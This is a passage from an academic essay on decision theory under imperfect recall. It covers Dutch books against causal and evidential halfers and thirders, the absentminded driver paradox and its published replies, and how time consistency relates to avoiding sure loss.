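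Schwarz defends causal decision theorists who lose money when someone pairs them with each other. In his example, each can open a box, and would have faced an expected loss of $15 by leaving it closed. Neither had a reason to leave hers closed, so he concludes that their joint loss doesn't show that either is irrational. White can't use this defence because, given what she knows, her bet alone lowers the account's expected balance by 2, whatever Black does. An evidential decision theorist can reply that comparing her options this way begs the question, because it holds Black's choice fixed, as CDT recommends. Yet both women would have agreed on Sunday to refuse their bets, and anyone writing one set of instructions for the pair would have told them to.

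These Dutch books concern acts that are evidence about similar choices, by the same agent or by someone like her. They don't apply when an act is evidence about something in the environment, such as a predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem. Conitzer suggests that an evidential decision theorist could apply the theory only to cases like Newcomb's, though he isn't sure how to draw the boundary coherently.

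### A book against causal thirders

None of the books so far works against thirders who follow CDT, but Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, argues that they too face a sure loss in a generalised version of Sleeping Beauty. He takes this as an argument for halfing, because Briggs had already found a book against thirders who follow EDT, so thirding would be unsafe with either decision theory. He also takes it as an argument against CDT, which would be unsafe with either belief because Hitchcock had already found a book against halfers who follow it.

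This would leave only halfers who follow EDT. But Conitzer's book guarantees them a loss unless they treat differently coloured rooms as unconnected. If all these books counted equally, every pairing of credences and decision theory would be open to a sure loss without that restriction.

Dutch books may not all count equally. By the argument from averages, a causal thirder can't suffer a sure loss from fair bets if the payoff of each bet doesn't depend on her other choices and her choices don't affect when she wakes. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* proves that she is safe under similar assumptions. So any Dutch book against her must use unfair bets or break one of these two conditions.

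Korzukhin's diagnosis suggests that the payoffs may depend on one another. He thinks CDT fails because it lets the values of outcomes the agent can rule out (epistemically impossible outcomes) influence her decision. If Beauty is certain that she will choose the same way at indistinguishable wakings, she can rule out accepting at one and refusing at the other. Considering this outcome doesn't harm a causal thirder when the payoffs simply add together, because she still accepts the same bets as an evidential halfer, who ignores it. But it can mislead her when the payoffs depend on one another.

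Suppose Beauty will wake on both Monday and Tuesday whatever happens, and at each waking someone asks her to sign a contract. She pays 1 if she signs on both days, 10 if she signs on only one, and nothing if she never signs. Suppose also that she expects to sign at every waking. Under CDT she holds her other signature fixed, so she compares paying 1 if she signs now with paying 10 if she refuses. She signs both times and loses 1 for certain, to avoid paying 10, which she knows won't happen. Under EDT she would compare paying 1 with paying nothing, and refuse.

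The contract meets the fairness conditions, since she gets the same offer at each waking and may know everything about it. But it is a weaker objection to CDT with thirding than Hitchcock's book is to CDT with halfing. A halfer who follows CDT accepts Hitchcock's waking bet whatever she expects to do at the other waking, while a thirder who follows CDT signs the contract only if she already expects to sign.

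A payoff can also depend on someone's prediction of the agent's choice, as in Newcomb's problem. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extends it to a Dutch book with bets at different times. The argument from averages does not apply when a prediction affects the payoffs, because it assumes that each course of events has the same probability whether Beauty accepts or refuses.

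## Testing for time consistency: the absentminded driver

To test for time consistency, we find the plan with the highest ex ante value and check whether the pairing gives the agent a reason to depart from it along the way. Unlike a Dutch book test, this involves no bookmaker. The standard case is the absentminded driver, who gets 0 if he leaves the highway at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second and gets home, and 1 if he drives past both and ends up at the motel. When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is.

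Let p be the probability that he drives on at any exit he comes to. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends at the motel with probability p², so

ex ante value = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A driver with this plan ends in the disastrous area a third of the time, but he still averages more than the 1.25 he would get by tossing a fair coin.

### Two pairings that keep the plan

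Suppose the driver holds the best plan, follows CDT and forms his beliefs by thirding. He is certain to reach the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so when he sees an exit he gives probability 3/5 to the first and 2/5 to the second. If he drives on at the first exit, he can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 from following his plan at the next. Therefore

value of leaving = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5,

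value of driving on = 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two acts are worth the same, so he has no reason to change his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan passes this check in every problem of this kind.

No other plan passes the test here. If he plans to drive on with probability p, leaving is worth 4p ÷ (1 + p) and driving on is worth (4 − 2p) ÷ (1 + p). Leaving is better when p is above 2/3, because he has a good chance of being at the second exit, and driving on is better when p is below 2/3, because he is probably at the first.

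A driver who follows EDT with double halfing reaches the same plan with a shorter calculation. He comes to an exit whatever he plans, so seeing one rules out no course of events, and his probabilities stay as they were in the bar. Under EDT he supposes that a new p would apply at both exits, so the expected value of choosing p is again 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3. Single halfing gives the same answer because both exits look alike.

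In this problem, both pairings satisfy even the strong form of time consistency. The evidential halfer thinks any p other than the planned one would be worse, while the causal thirder is indifferent between all his options at the exit. He values each option at 8/5, though in the bar he valued the plan at only 4/3.

That rise in value is another instance of the expectation paradox. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion to their main reply, Aumann, Hart and Perry use a lottery to show that such a predictable rise can be reasonable. A passenger passes one or two intersections that he can't tell apart. After the first, the trip ends at A with probability 1/2. Otherwise it continues to the second and ends at B or C with equal probability. At each intersection he may buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the trip ends at C.

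At the start, the chance of C is 1/4, so a single ticket is worth $25. At an intersection, a thirder gives C a probability of 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so he values the ticket at about $33 and buys it. He is right to buy, because buying at every intersection earns him $5 on average. He buys a second ticket only on trips that reach the second intersection, where the chance of C is 1/2.

### Piccione and Rubinstein's paradox

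In the original version, the driver has no coin, so his best plan is to always drive on, which is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2. He now wants to leave, though he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences are the same. But if he reasons that he would also have left at the first exit, he must conclude that he is there now and should drive on.

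Piccione and Rubinstein thought that two reasonable principles conflict here. The first is that the driver should keep to the best plan unless his information or preferences change. The second is that he should always maximise his expected payoff given his current beliefs.

They found that a coin doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose the driver's plan is p = 2/3, and at an exit he considers switching to a new probability p from now on, meaning at this exit and at any later one. With thirding, the switch is worth

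3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

The best new value is p = 1/3, which gives him an expected payoff of 9/5, compared with 8/5 for keeping to his plan. He therefore wants to drive on less often.

If his plan were p = 1/3 from the start, he would want to change that too. He would assign probability 3/4 to being at the first exit and switch to p = 1/2. A driver who started with p = 1/2 would switch to 5/12, and further reviews would bring p closer to 4/9, alternating above and below it. The only plan he would not change on review is p = 4/9, which has him leave with probability 5/9 at each exit he reaches. Its ex ante value is about 1.19, less than he would get by tossing a fair coin at each exit.

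The driver finds p = 1/3 attractive because he holds the past fixed. He gives probability 2/5 to having already passed the first exit while following a plan under which he usually drives on, and he would like to be more cautious from now on. But if he reasons this way at the second exit, he also reasons this way at the first, and using p = 1/3 at both gives him an average payoff of only 1.

Changing the belief rule doesn't help if the driver still assumes that he controls this exit and later ones. With double halfing and an even split, he would change his probability of continuing from 2/3 to 5/12, and the only plan he would not revise is p = 1/2.

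The result changes again if his beliefs also shift with the plan he is considering. In that case he supposes that he has used the new p at every exit, so thirding gives the first exit a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + p). This is EDT with thirding, and the value of a new p is

(8p − 6p²) ÷ (1 + p).

The maximum is at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. At an exit, the driver values this plan at about 1.67, although its expected payoff before the trip is only about 1.28. He prefers it to 2/3 because thirding counts each trip's payoff once for every exit he reaches, then divides by the expected number of exits reached, 1 + p. Lowering p from 2/3 reduces his average winnings per trip, but it also reduces the divisor.

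Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, interprets Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation as a mistaken application of EDT, because it keeps the probability of being at the first exit at 3/5 whatever p the driver considers. But a driver can consistently keep his beliefs about the past fixed if he believes that his choice determines only what he does at this exit and later ones.

The conflict can arise even when the agent can randomise but the best plan doesn't. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent chooses L or R at up to two indistinguishable points, then chooses once more between L and R at a point it can recognise. L three times pays 1, L followed by R twice pays 3, and everything else pays nothing. The best plan is always L. At the indistinguishable points, an agent with this plan thinks it equally likely to be at either, so it expects 1.5 from switching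 to R for the rest, compared with 1 from keeping to the plan.

CDT with thirding doesn't make the agent choose badly here. The agent considers changing only its present choice and expects to choose L at the end, so R is worth nothing. Under EDT with double halfing, choosing R at both indistinguishable points is also worth nothing.

### What the driver controls at an exit

The journal that published the paradox in 1997 printed several replies alongside it. Most defended p = 2/3 but differed on how the driver should arrive at that value.

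Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argued that there is no paradox, because the driver's decision in the bar differs from his decision at an exit. He can coordinate what he does at the two exits only while he is in the bar. Once he is at an exit, he controls only what he does there, but he knows that the same reasoning applies at the other. He should therefore choose a p that is best at his current exit if he expects to use the same p at the other, and only 2/3 qualifies. Their solution is CDT with thirding, though they didn't use those terms.

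Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two agents. A random draw determines which agent would act at the first exit and which at the second, and each treats the other's behaviour as given. No agent acts twice, so neither is absentminded. If both agents must use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is to drive on with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that anyone would see the drive home in this way, and pointed out that the new game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. Its expected payoff is 2, which no plan in the original problem can achieve.

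Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, challenged the assumption about control with an example that involves only the milder kind of forgetting. A woman can take 3 and stop, or watch a coin toss. After the toss, she can stop with 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets how the coin landed and has to guess. A correct guess pays 5 on heads and 6 on tails, and a wrong guess pays nothing. Her best plan is to watch, stop after heads, go on after tails and then guess tails, for an expected payoff of 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 6 = 4.

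When she sees heads, she may be tempted to go on and guess heads for a payoff of 5. By Piccione and Rubinstein's standard, this gives her a reason to change her plan. Battigalli objected that when the time came to guess, she would have no sign that she had departed from her plan. She would assume she had followed it, conclude the coin had landed tails, and guess tails.

He therefore let the agent revise its present action and its behaviour in situations the original plan would never reach, while keeping to the plan elsewhere. The driver's plan reaches both exits with positive probability, so he can't change his instructions for the other exit and has no reason to depart from 2/3. Battigalli proved that every best plan passes this test. Some inferior plans also pass. For example, if the woman plans to go on only after heads and then guess heads, she averages 3.5, but she has no reason to depart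 from that plan at any single step.

Piccione and Rubinstein answered that an agent who can't pass on information may still be able to pass on orders. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them whether to fire. Someone may forget the details of a long report but remember what she decided after reading it. This is true of some agents, but if the woman could remember such a decision, Battigalli's tree would leave out something she could do.

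Joseph Halpern proposed that the driver reconsiders his plan only the first time he reaches an exit. He would then be sure he was at the first exit, so his calculation would be the same as in the bar and he would keep to 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein found this hard to justify. A driver who is content with his plan can't rule out being at the second exit, because he could have been just as content at the first, even if a driver who wants to change his plan can perhaps infer that he hasn't had the chance before.

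Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, tried to reconcile some of the other replies. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, he also described a driver who expects his chosen strategy to hold now and at all future exits, which leads back to p = 4/9. Lipman denied that there is one true way to model how an agent with imperfect recall sees its situation. Piccione and Rubinstein agreed, but still accepted that a driver who could commit himself in the bar should commit to the best plan.

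To defend the assumption that the driver may control later exits, Piccione and Rubinstein described a computer program that calculates the rational probability of driving on. Each time the driver consults it, he may accept its answer or replace the program for the rest of the trip with one that always gives a different probability. If the program gives 2/3 and the replacement would give 1/3, a thirder expects a payoff of 8/5 from accepting and 9/5 from replacing. He will accept the program's answer over any replacement only if that answer is 4/9.

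But the option to replace the program changes the decision tree, and so changes the best plan. The replacement carries information from the first exit to the second, much as a knot in the driver's handkerchief would. With these two programs, always accepting is worth 4/3, while replacing at random a quarter of the time he is asked is worth

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 × (1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 2) = 1.375.

The driver who wants to replace the program is therefore responding to a real opportunity. CDT with thirding takes this into account, because replacing the program causes him to act differently at later exits. In the original story he cannot replace the program, so CDT is right to hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed.

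Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, also concluded that the driver only appears to be in danger of abandoning his plan. The driver's evaluation changes on the road because his circumstances have changed, even though he expected them to. When he reaches an exit, he may already have passed the other one, and then he can no longer carry out the whole of any strategy he compared in the bar.

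These defences of 2/3 assume that the driver's information sets divide his decision points into separate groups. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops this assumption and constructs a case in which the best plan fails Aumann, Hart and Perry's test. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who doesn't fit the assumption because he recognises the first exit but can't tell which exit he is at when he reaches the second. His information set at the first exit contains only that exit, while his information set at the second contains both, so the two sets overlap.

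### Causal halfers, and drivers without a coin

If the driver combines CDT with halfing, he departs from the best plan. If he splits the probability of reaching both exits evenly between them, then under the best plan he gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit. Leaving is then worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 and driving on is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so he would rather drive on. The two acts have the same value only if he plans to drive on with probability (13 − √73) ÷ 6, or about 0.74. That plan is worth about 1.32 beforehand, slightly less than the best plan's 4/3.

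In a blog post, *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz argued that even this plan would not satisfy the driver. Suppose a halfer decides to toss a fair coin and drive on if it lands tails. She gives probability 1/2 to being at the first exit with the coin landing heads, 1/4 to being at the first exit with it landing tails, and 1/4 to being at the second exit. Conditional on being at the first exit, her probability for tails is only 1/4 ÷ 3/4 = 1/3. Single halfers likewise raise their probability for heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday.

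To such a halfer, tossing a coin seems a poor way to get past the first exit. Schwarz simplified the payoffs to 1 for getting home and 0 for everything else. If the driver expects to toss a fair coin, she values tossing it at 1/4 and driving on at 1/2. But if she drives on at every exit, she will never get home. Whatever she expects to do, she prefers either always leaving or always driving on to any mixture of the two, and settling on either makes the other more attractive. She can settle at 0.74 only if she values tossing a coin as the average of the two acts' values, using the coin's actual chances at both exits.

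For each way of reasoning at an exit, the table gives the plan that the driver has no reason to change.

| What he supposes his choice settles | Beliefs | Chance of driving on | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| This exit only (CDT) | Thirding | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| This exit only (CDT) | Halfing, even split | 0.74, or none on Schwarz's account | 1.32, or none |
| Every exit (EDT) | Double halfing | 2/3 | 1.33 |
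| Every exit (EDT) | Thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| This exit and later ones | Thirding | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| This exit and later ones | Halfing, even split | 1/2 | 1.25 |

In an unpublished draft, *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) blamed the paradox on thirding, because a halfer who follows EDT makes the same calculation at the exit as in the bar. This explanation leaves out the thirder who follows CDT, who also keeps to the planned 2/3. Schwarz had several objections to how Aumann, Hart and Perry reached that answer.

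One objection is that their solution works only for special payoffs. Schwarz thought that no plan would meet their conditions if the first exit led to another motel, worth 1, but this is a mistake. Leaving is then worth (1 + 4p) ÷ (1 + p), and driving on is still worth (4 − 2p) ÷ (1 + p). These are equal at p = 1/2, which is also the best plan beforehand.

A better objection is that the driver is indifferent. If he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, every option at this exit is worth 8/5, so he has no particular reason to choose 2/3. He knows he would be just as indifferent at the other exit, so it is unclear why he should expect 2/3 there. The plan he made in the bar can resolve this, since it gives him that expectation and he has no reason to depart from it. A driver who woke up on the highway without a plan would need some other reason to expect 2/3.

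Aumann, Hart and Perry found the version without a coin uninteresting, whereas Piccione and Rubinstein thought the paradox was strongest there. The two successful pairings give different results in this version. Under EDT with double halfing, always driving on is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0, so the driver keeps to the best plan available. Under CDT with thirding, he has a reason to depart from either plan. Leaving is worth 2 if he expects to drive on, and driving on is worth 4 if he expects to leave, because he must then be at the first exit.

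Schwarz's 2015 paper suggests that such a driver may end up undecided. If he thinks he might act differently at the two exits, leaving and driving on are equally attractive when he gives driving on a probability of 2/3. If he is certain he will do the same at both, they are equally attractive at 4/5. He then gives probability 2/5 to being at the first exit and set to drive on at both, 2/5 to being at the second exit and set to drive on, and 1/5 to being at the first exit and set to leave at any exit he reaches. Leaving is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, and driving on is worth 2/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 4 = 8/5. His state of mind is stable, but it doesn't determine whether he should leave or drive on.

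### A defence of 0.53

Milano and Perea (2024) argue in *Rational updating at the crossroads* that the driver should drive on with probability 0.53 once he sees an exit, although they agree that 2/3 is best when he plans in the bar. They claim that this solution is time consistent and that no other solution protects him from a sure loss.

They first avoid the conflict by changing the story so that the driver may fail to notice an exit. If he misses one, he drives past it whatever he planned and forgets it. Before he sets out, he assigns probabilities to missing neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both. Planning to drive on is worth 1. Planning to leave gets him home only if he misses just the first exit, and takes him to the motel if he misses both. When he sees an exit, he learns that he won't miss both. Both plans would have taken him to the motel in that case, so ruling it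 out can't change which plan is better. The plan is therefore time consistent. The original driver, however, notices every exit he comes to, and his difficulty is that he can't tell which one it is.

Their argument for 0.53 keeps the original story. They divide each of the three possible trips into two periods, which gives six possibilities, and split each trip's probability evenly between its periods. In the first period, the driver is at the first exit. In the second, he is either at the second exit or on the scary road beyond the first exit. Seeing an exit rules out the scary road, so ordinary conditionalization gives the first exit a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + p). They then vary p at both exits and get the same formula as EDT with thirding, which yields 0.53.

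The result depends on counting the scary road as a moment the driver might have been in. If the first exit were the only moment that counted on that trip, seeing an exit would not rule anything out, and the answer would be 2/3. Milano and Perea acknowledge this alternative but reject it because they think it exposes the driver to a sure loss. Single halfers face the same question about which moments count when they choose a reference class.

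To show this, they have a bookmaker bet with him in the bar and again at every exit. Each bet is on whether he will reach a safe harbour, meaning his home or the motel. Let s be his probability for a safe harbour in the bar, and q his probability for it at an exit. They prove that he is safe from a sure loss exactly when

q ÷ (1 − q) = 2s ÷ (1 − s).

The 2 appears because he passes two exits on a trip to a safe harbour and only one on a trip to the scary road. The proof is sound, but it limits only what he may believe at an exit, given how he drives. If he drives on with probability 2/3, s is 2/3 and q has to be 4/5, which is what thirding gives. If he drives on with probability 0.53, q has to be about 0.69, and both drivers pass. The theorem therefore doesn't single out 0.53, and it doesn't support the paper's further claim that committing to 2/3 would expose him to a sure loss.

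Milano and Perea's figure of 0.53 comes from their calculation of the best p, which values acts differently than the theorem does. When the driver considers a bet, they have him count only the bet in front of him, because he doesn't control what he does at the other exit. But when he chooses how to drive, they apply his choice at both exits. They say that 0.53 doesn't depend on EDT. Yet if the driver kept the beliefs they give him and chose how to drive the way he chooses bets, he would be following CDT with thirding, and the answer would be 2/3.

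If the driver instead chose his bets the way he chooses how to drive, a bookmaker could exploit him. Suppose he drives on with probability 0.53, and the stakes are too small to affect how he drives.

| | Safe harbour | Scary road |
|---|---|---|
| Bet in the bar | −14 | +16 |
| Bet at the first exit | +5 | −20 |
| Bet at the second exit | +5 | (not reached) |
| Total | −4 | −4 |

In the bar, the driver accepts his bet because its expected gain is about 0.2. At an exit, he expects to accept at both exits if he accepts here, so he values the bet at roughly 0.69 × 10 − 0.31 × 20 = 0.7 and accepts. He loses 4 wherever he ends up. This example adapts Briggs's Dutch book against evidential thirders to the absentminded driver.

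Milano and Perea base their claim about time consistency on the driver's learning that he isn't on the scary road. They argue that changing a plan in response to news isn't inconsistent, and that Reflection doesn't require the driver's beliefs in the bar to match his later ones. He can't recognise "later" when it comes, because he never knows whether he is at the first exit. This explains how his beliefs can change predictably without irrationality, but not why his plan should change. A causal thirder who starts with p = 2/3 also raises his probability for a safe harbour, from 2/3 to 4/5, and still has no reason to depart from his plan.

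A driver who takes their advice departs from the best plan, so his reasoning is not even weakly time consistent by the definition used here. Milano and Perea accept that he should choose 2/3 if he had to fix his choice in the bar. They also say that if he can reconsider on the road, he cannot rationally commit himself to either 2/3 or 0.53. A driver who chooses afresh at each exit averages about 1.28 per trip, compared with 1.33 for one who keeps to the plan from the bar.

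## Why avoiding sure loss is weaker than time consistency

If a driver follows Milano and Perea's advice and judges each bet on its own, their bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from him. But he isn't time consistent, because he drives on with probability 0.53 and earns less on average than he would have under the plan he made in the bar. Strong time consistency is a stricter requirement than avoiding sure loss, and any agent that meets it also avoids sure loss. Weak time consistency doesn't guarantee this, because an agent with no reason to depart from the best plan may also have no reason to depart from a plan that is certain to lose money.

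### What each test implies about the other

Suppose we write a bookmaker's scheme as a decision tree in which the agent accepts or declines each offer. Declining everything costs nothing, so the best plan has an ex ante value of at least 0. A plan that accepts a Dutch book loses money on every course of events, so its value is below 0 and it can't be the best plan. Under a strongly time-consistent pairing, the agent has a reason to depart from every plan except the best ones, so it has a reason to depart from the losing plan at some information set that the plan reaches.

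The proof only works if the agent can decline everything for free. If declining everything cost 5, a plan that was certain to lose 1 might be the best one available.

Avoiding sure loss does not guarantee time consistency. An agent that declines every bet, whatever the terms, is never open to a Dutch book, because no bookmaker can take money from it. But it would also turn down a free ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. The best plan is to take the ticket, and the agent departs from that plan as soon as the offer arrives, so it is not even weakly time consistent.

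An agent can avoid losing money and still choose a policy with a lower expected payoff than another it could have followed. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Beauty presses Left or Right at each waking. Left pays 3 if the coin landed Heads, Right pays 2 if it landed Tails, and a wrong guess pays nothing. Beforehand, always pressing Left is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, and always pressing Right is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2, because she wakes twice on Tails. A halfer who follows CDT values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1 when she wakes, so she presses Left.

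In a second version, Left pays 5 on Heads, which makes always pressing Left worth 2.5. A thirder who follows EDT now makes the mistake of pressing Right, because she values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 4 = 8/3.

| | Left pays 3 on Heads | Left pays 5 on Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | Right | Left |
| CDT with halfing | Left | Left |
| CDT with thirding | Right | Left |
| EDT with halfing | Right | Left |
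| EDT with thirding | Right | Right |

Nobody can lose money here, because no payment is negative. But whether a mistake counts as a loss depends on the starting point. Suppose that in the first version Beauty receives the payments for Right unless she asks to swap. A swap gains 3 on Heads and gives up 2 at each Tails waking. A halfer who follows CDT values it at 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 2 = 0.5 and swaps every time, which costs her 0.5 on average. A Sunday bet that loses 3.5 on Heads and wins 3.5 on Tails then leaves her 0.5 worse off either way. (The bookmaker again adds a penny to make her want the Sunday bet.)

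A bookmaker with suitable side bets can exploit Beauty when she trades a better plan for a worse one, but he cannot exploit an agent that already has a bad plan and refuses to trade.

### The slope of ex ante value

To find out which plans a pairing lets the agent keep, we can ask how ex ante value changes when the plan changes slightly. Take again the game with two information sets, the first of which the agent may visit twice. The ex ante value of a plan there is

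5 × P(L) × P(R) × P(X) + P(R) × P(Y).

Suppose the agent raises the probability of an act by a tiny amount ε at every node of an information set. On some courses of events this may change what it does at two nodes, but the chance of that is of the order of ε², which is negligible when ε is small enough. To a first approximation, we can therefore consider the nodes one at a time. Ex ante value changes by ε times the sum, over all the nodes in the set, of

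probability of reaching the node × expected payoff from taking the act there and following the plan afterwards.

CDT with thirding values the act by almost the same sum. The only difference is that thirding divides each node's probability by the expected number of visits to the set. Hence

slope of ex ante value = expected number of visits × value of the act under CDT with thirding.

The best plan in the game mixes L and R equally and then chooses X. Under this plan, the slope for L is 5 × P(R) × P(X) = 2.5. This equals the agent's expected number of visits, 1.5, multiplied by 5/3, the value of L under CDT with thirding.

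The probabilities in a plan must sum to 1, so the agent can raise one only by lowering another. To a first approximation, a small shift of probability from one act to another improves the plan if the second act has the steeper slope. The slopes at an information set all share the number of visits as a factor, so the act with the steepest slope is also the act that CDT with thirding values most. A plan is therefore an equilibrium of this pairing exactly when no small shift of probability improves it to a first approximation. Tewolde and colleagues prove this and show that the equilibria are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points, which satisfy a standard condition that every local maximum of such a problem meets.

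EDT with double halfing also considers large changes, in which the agent imagines replacing its whole mixture of acts at the current information set while keeping the rest of the plan. Such a change can't affect whether the agent reaches the set, because it hasn't acted there before it first arrives. Nor can it affect courses of events that miss the set. The agent therefore ranks the replacements exactly as it would have at the start. A plan is an equilibrium of this pairing when no change at a single information set would raise its ex ante value. Tewolde and colleagues compare the agent to a team with one player for each information set, who all receive the same payoff. The equilibria are the plans in which no player can help the team by changing only its own strategy.

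A ranking follows from these two descriptions. Every plan with the highest ex ante value is an equilibrium of EDT with double halfing, since no change could improve it, and so no change at one information set could. Every equilibrium of EDT with double halfing is in turn an equilibrium of CDT with thirding. If CDT with thirding gave the agent a reason to depart, some small shift of probability would raise ex ante value, and an agent that follows EDT would already have considered that shift. (This step assumes that the agent may consider mixed actions.)

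The ranking implies that both pairings are weakly time consistent. Since a best plan always exists, both also have at least one equilibrium in every such game, which is not guaranteed when several players with imperfect recall face each other. Tewolde and colleagues credit the ranking to *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, a 2022 working paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. They credit the slope formula and the account of EDT's equilibria to that paper and to Piccione and Rubinstein.

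### Equilibria that fall short

Neither pairing is strongly time consistent, and three plans in the same game show why.

| Plan | Ex ante value | Equilibrium of EDT with double halfing | Equilibrium of CDT with thirding |
|---|---|---|---|
| L or R with probability 1/2 each, then X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes |
| R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| C, then X | 0 | No | Yes |

An agent that plans to choose C and then X gets nothing. If it follows CDT, it evaluates a single departure from this plan, and no single departure gains anything because the agent needs both L and R to win 5. Moving a probability of ε from C to an equal mixture of L and R gains 5 × ε/2 × ε/2, or 0.0125 when ε is 1/10. This gain is proportional to ε², so its slope at ε = 0 is zero and CDT with thirding gives no reason to change. An agent that follows EDT evaluates the whole change to the equal mixture, which is worth 5/4, and rejects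 C.

The plan to choose R and then Y is worth 1. If the agent expects to choose Y, only choosing R immediately yields anything, so it has no reason to try L. If it expects to choose R immediately, Y yields 1 and X yields nothing. To reach the best plan, it must change its choices at both information sets together, and neither pairing evaluates such a change.

Both gaps disappear if chance chooses between X and Y with equal probability. The agent then controls only the first information set, and Tewolde and colleagues find a single equilibrium of CDT with thirding. It mixes R with probability 0.6 and L with probability 0.4, and it is worth 0.9. (They print these two probabilities the other way round, but that plan is worth only 0.8.)

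CDT can go wrong even with one information set and two acts. Suppose the absentminded driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. He should obviously always drive on. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his ex ante value is

1 − p + 2p²,

which is 2 when p = 1 and 1 when p = 0. But suppose he expects to leave. He is then certain that he is at the first exit. If he drove on, he would leave at the next exit and get 0, so CDT with thirding tells him to leave and take the 1. He treats his own next choice as an obstacle that he can't move.

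The plan p = 1/4 is also an equilibrium of CDT with thirding, even though its value of 0.875 is the lowest of any plan on this road, because the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. This equilibrium is fragile, since a driver who was slightly more likely to drive on would prefer to drive on for certain. Leaving every time is not fragile in this way. Under EDT with double halfing, the driver compares values of p that apply at both exits, and only p = 1 is an equilibrium. When there is a single information set, every equilibrium of EDT with double halfing is a best plan.

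Some inferior equilibria arise without forgetting. Suppose an agent with perfect recall can stop and take 1, or go on to a choice between 0 and 2. If it plans to take the 0 after going on, it has a reason to stop, and it never reaches the choice where it would discover its mistake. Such an agent can avoid this by planning its last choice first. This doesn't help on the driver's road or with the plan "R, then Y", where the agent reaches all its information sets and still finds nothing to change.

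### When bets depend on one another

An inferior equilibrium can also be a sure loss. Suppose someone offers Beauty a contract on both Monday and Tuesday. It costs her 1 if she signs twice, 10 if she signs once and nothing if she never signs. This is equivalent to a fee of 10 for the first signature and a refund of 9 for the second.

If the two wakings look alike, a plan to sign with probability q at each is worth

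19q² − 20q.

Never signing is worth 0 and always signing is worth −1. Signing slightly less often than always is even worse, with a value of about −1.85 at q = 0.95. So a thirder who follows CDT and expects to sign has no reason to stop, whereas an agent who combines EDT with double halfing refuses.

Now suppose she wakes in a white room on Monday and a black one on Tuesday, and forgets Monday's choice. Her two choices are in different information sets.

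| | Signs in the black room | Refuses in the black room |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in the white room | −1 | −10 |
| Refuses in the white room | −10 | 0 |

If she expects to sign in the black room, signing in the white room costs 1 and refusing costs 10. The same holds with the colours swapped. EDT with double halfing now gives the same advice as CDT with thirding, because it holds fixed her choice in the other room, where she has different information. Signing in both rooms is an equilibrium under both pairings and guarantees a loss, although both pairings are weakly time consistent.

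She could avoid this sure loss by treating her choice in one room as evidence about her choice in the other. She would then compare losing 1 with losing nothing, and refuse. But Conitzer's Dutch book with coloured rooms exposes her to another sure loss by exploiting this reasoning.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a game, *Three Awakenings*, that, unlike the contract, can leave Beauty with less than she could have had whichever act she expects of herself. She wakes on exactly three days and presses Left or Right on each. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. Suppose she is certain that she makes the same choice on both of the other days. Pressing Right today then gets her $300 instead of $200 if she presses Left on those days, and $100 instead of nothing if she presses Right on them.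 Under CDT she therefore presses Right in either case, and ends up with $100 when she could have had $200.

We can turn this into a Dutch book by subtracting $200 from every payment. Choosing Right then means accepting a bet, which she can do on each day. In total, she gains $100 if she accepts once, loses $200 if she accepts twice, loses $100 if she accepts all three times, and breaks even if she always declines. A Beauty who follows CDT and is certain that her other two choices match each other accepts every time and loses $100. Her beliefs about which day it is can't be the cause of the loss, because no coin is involved, and halfers and thirders agree that each day has probability 1/3.

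These results don't contradict weak time consistency. In the original game, if Beauty may randomise, her best plan is to press Right with probability about 0.15, which is worth about $221. CDT with thirding gives her no reason to depart from this plan, because the argument for pressing Right assumes that her other two choices are certain to match, and under the randomised plan they may differ.

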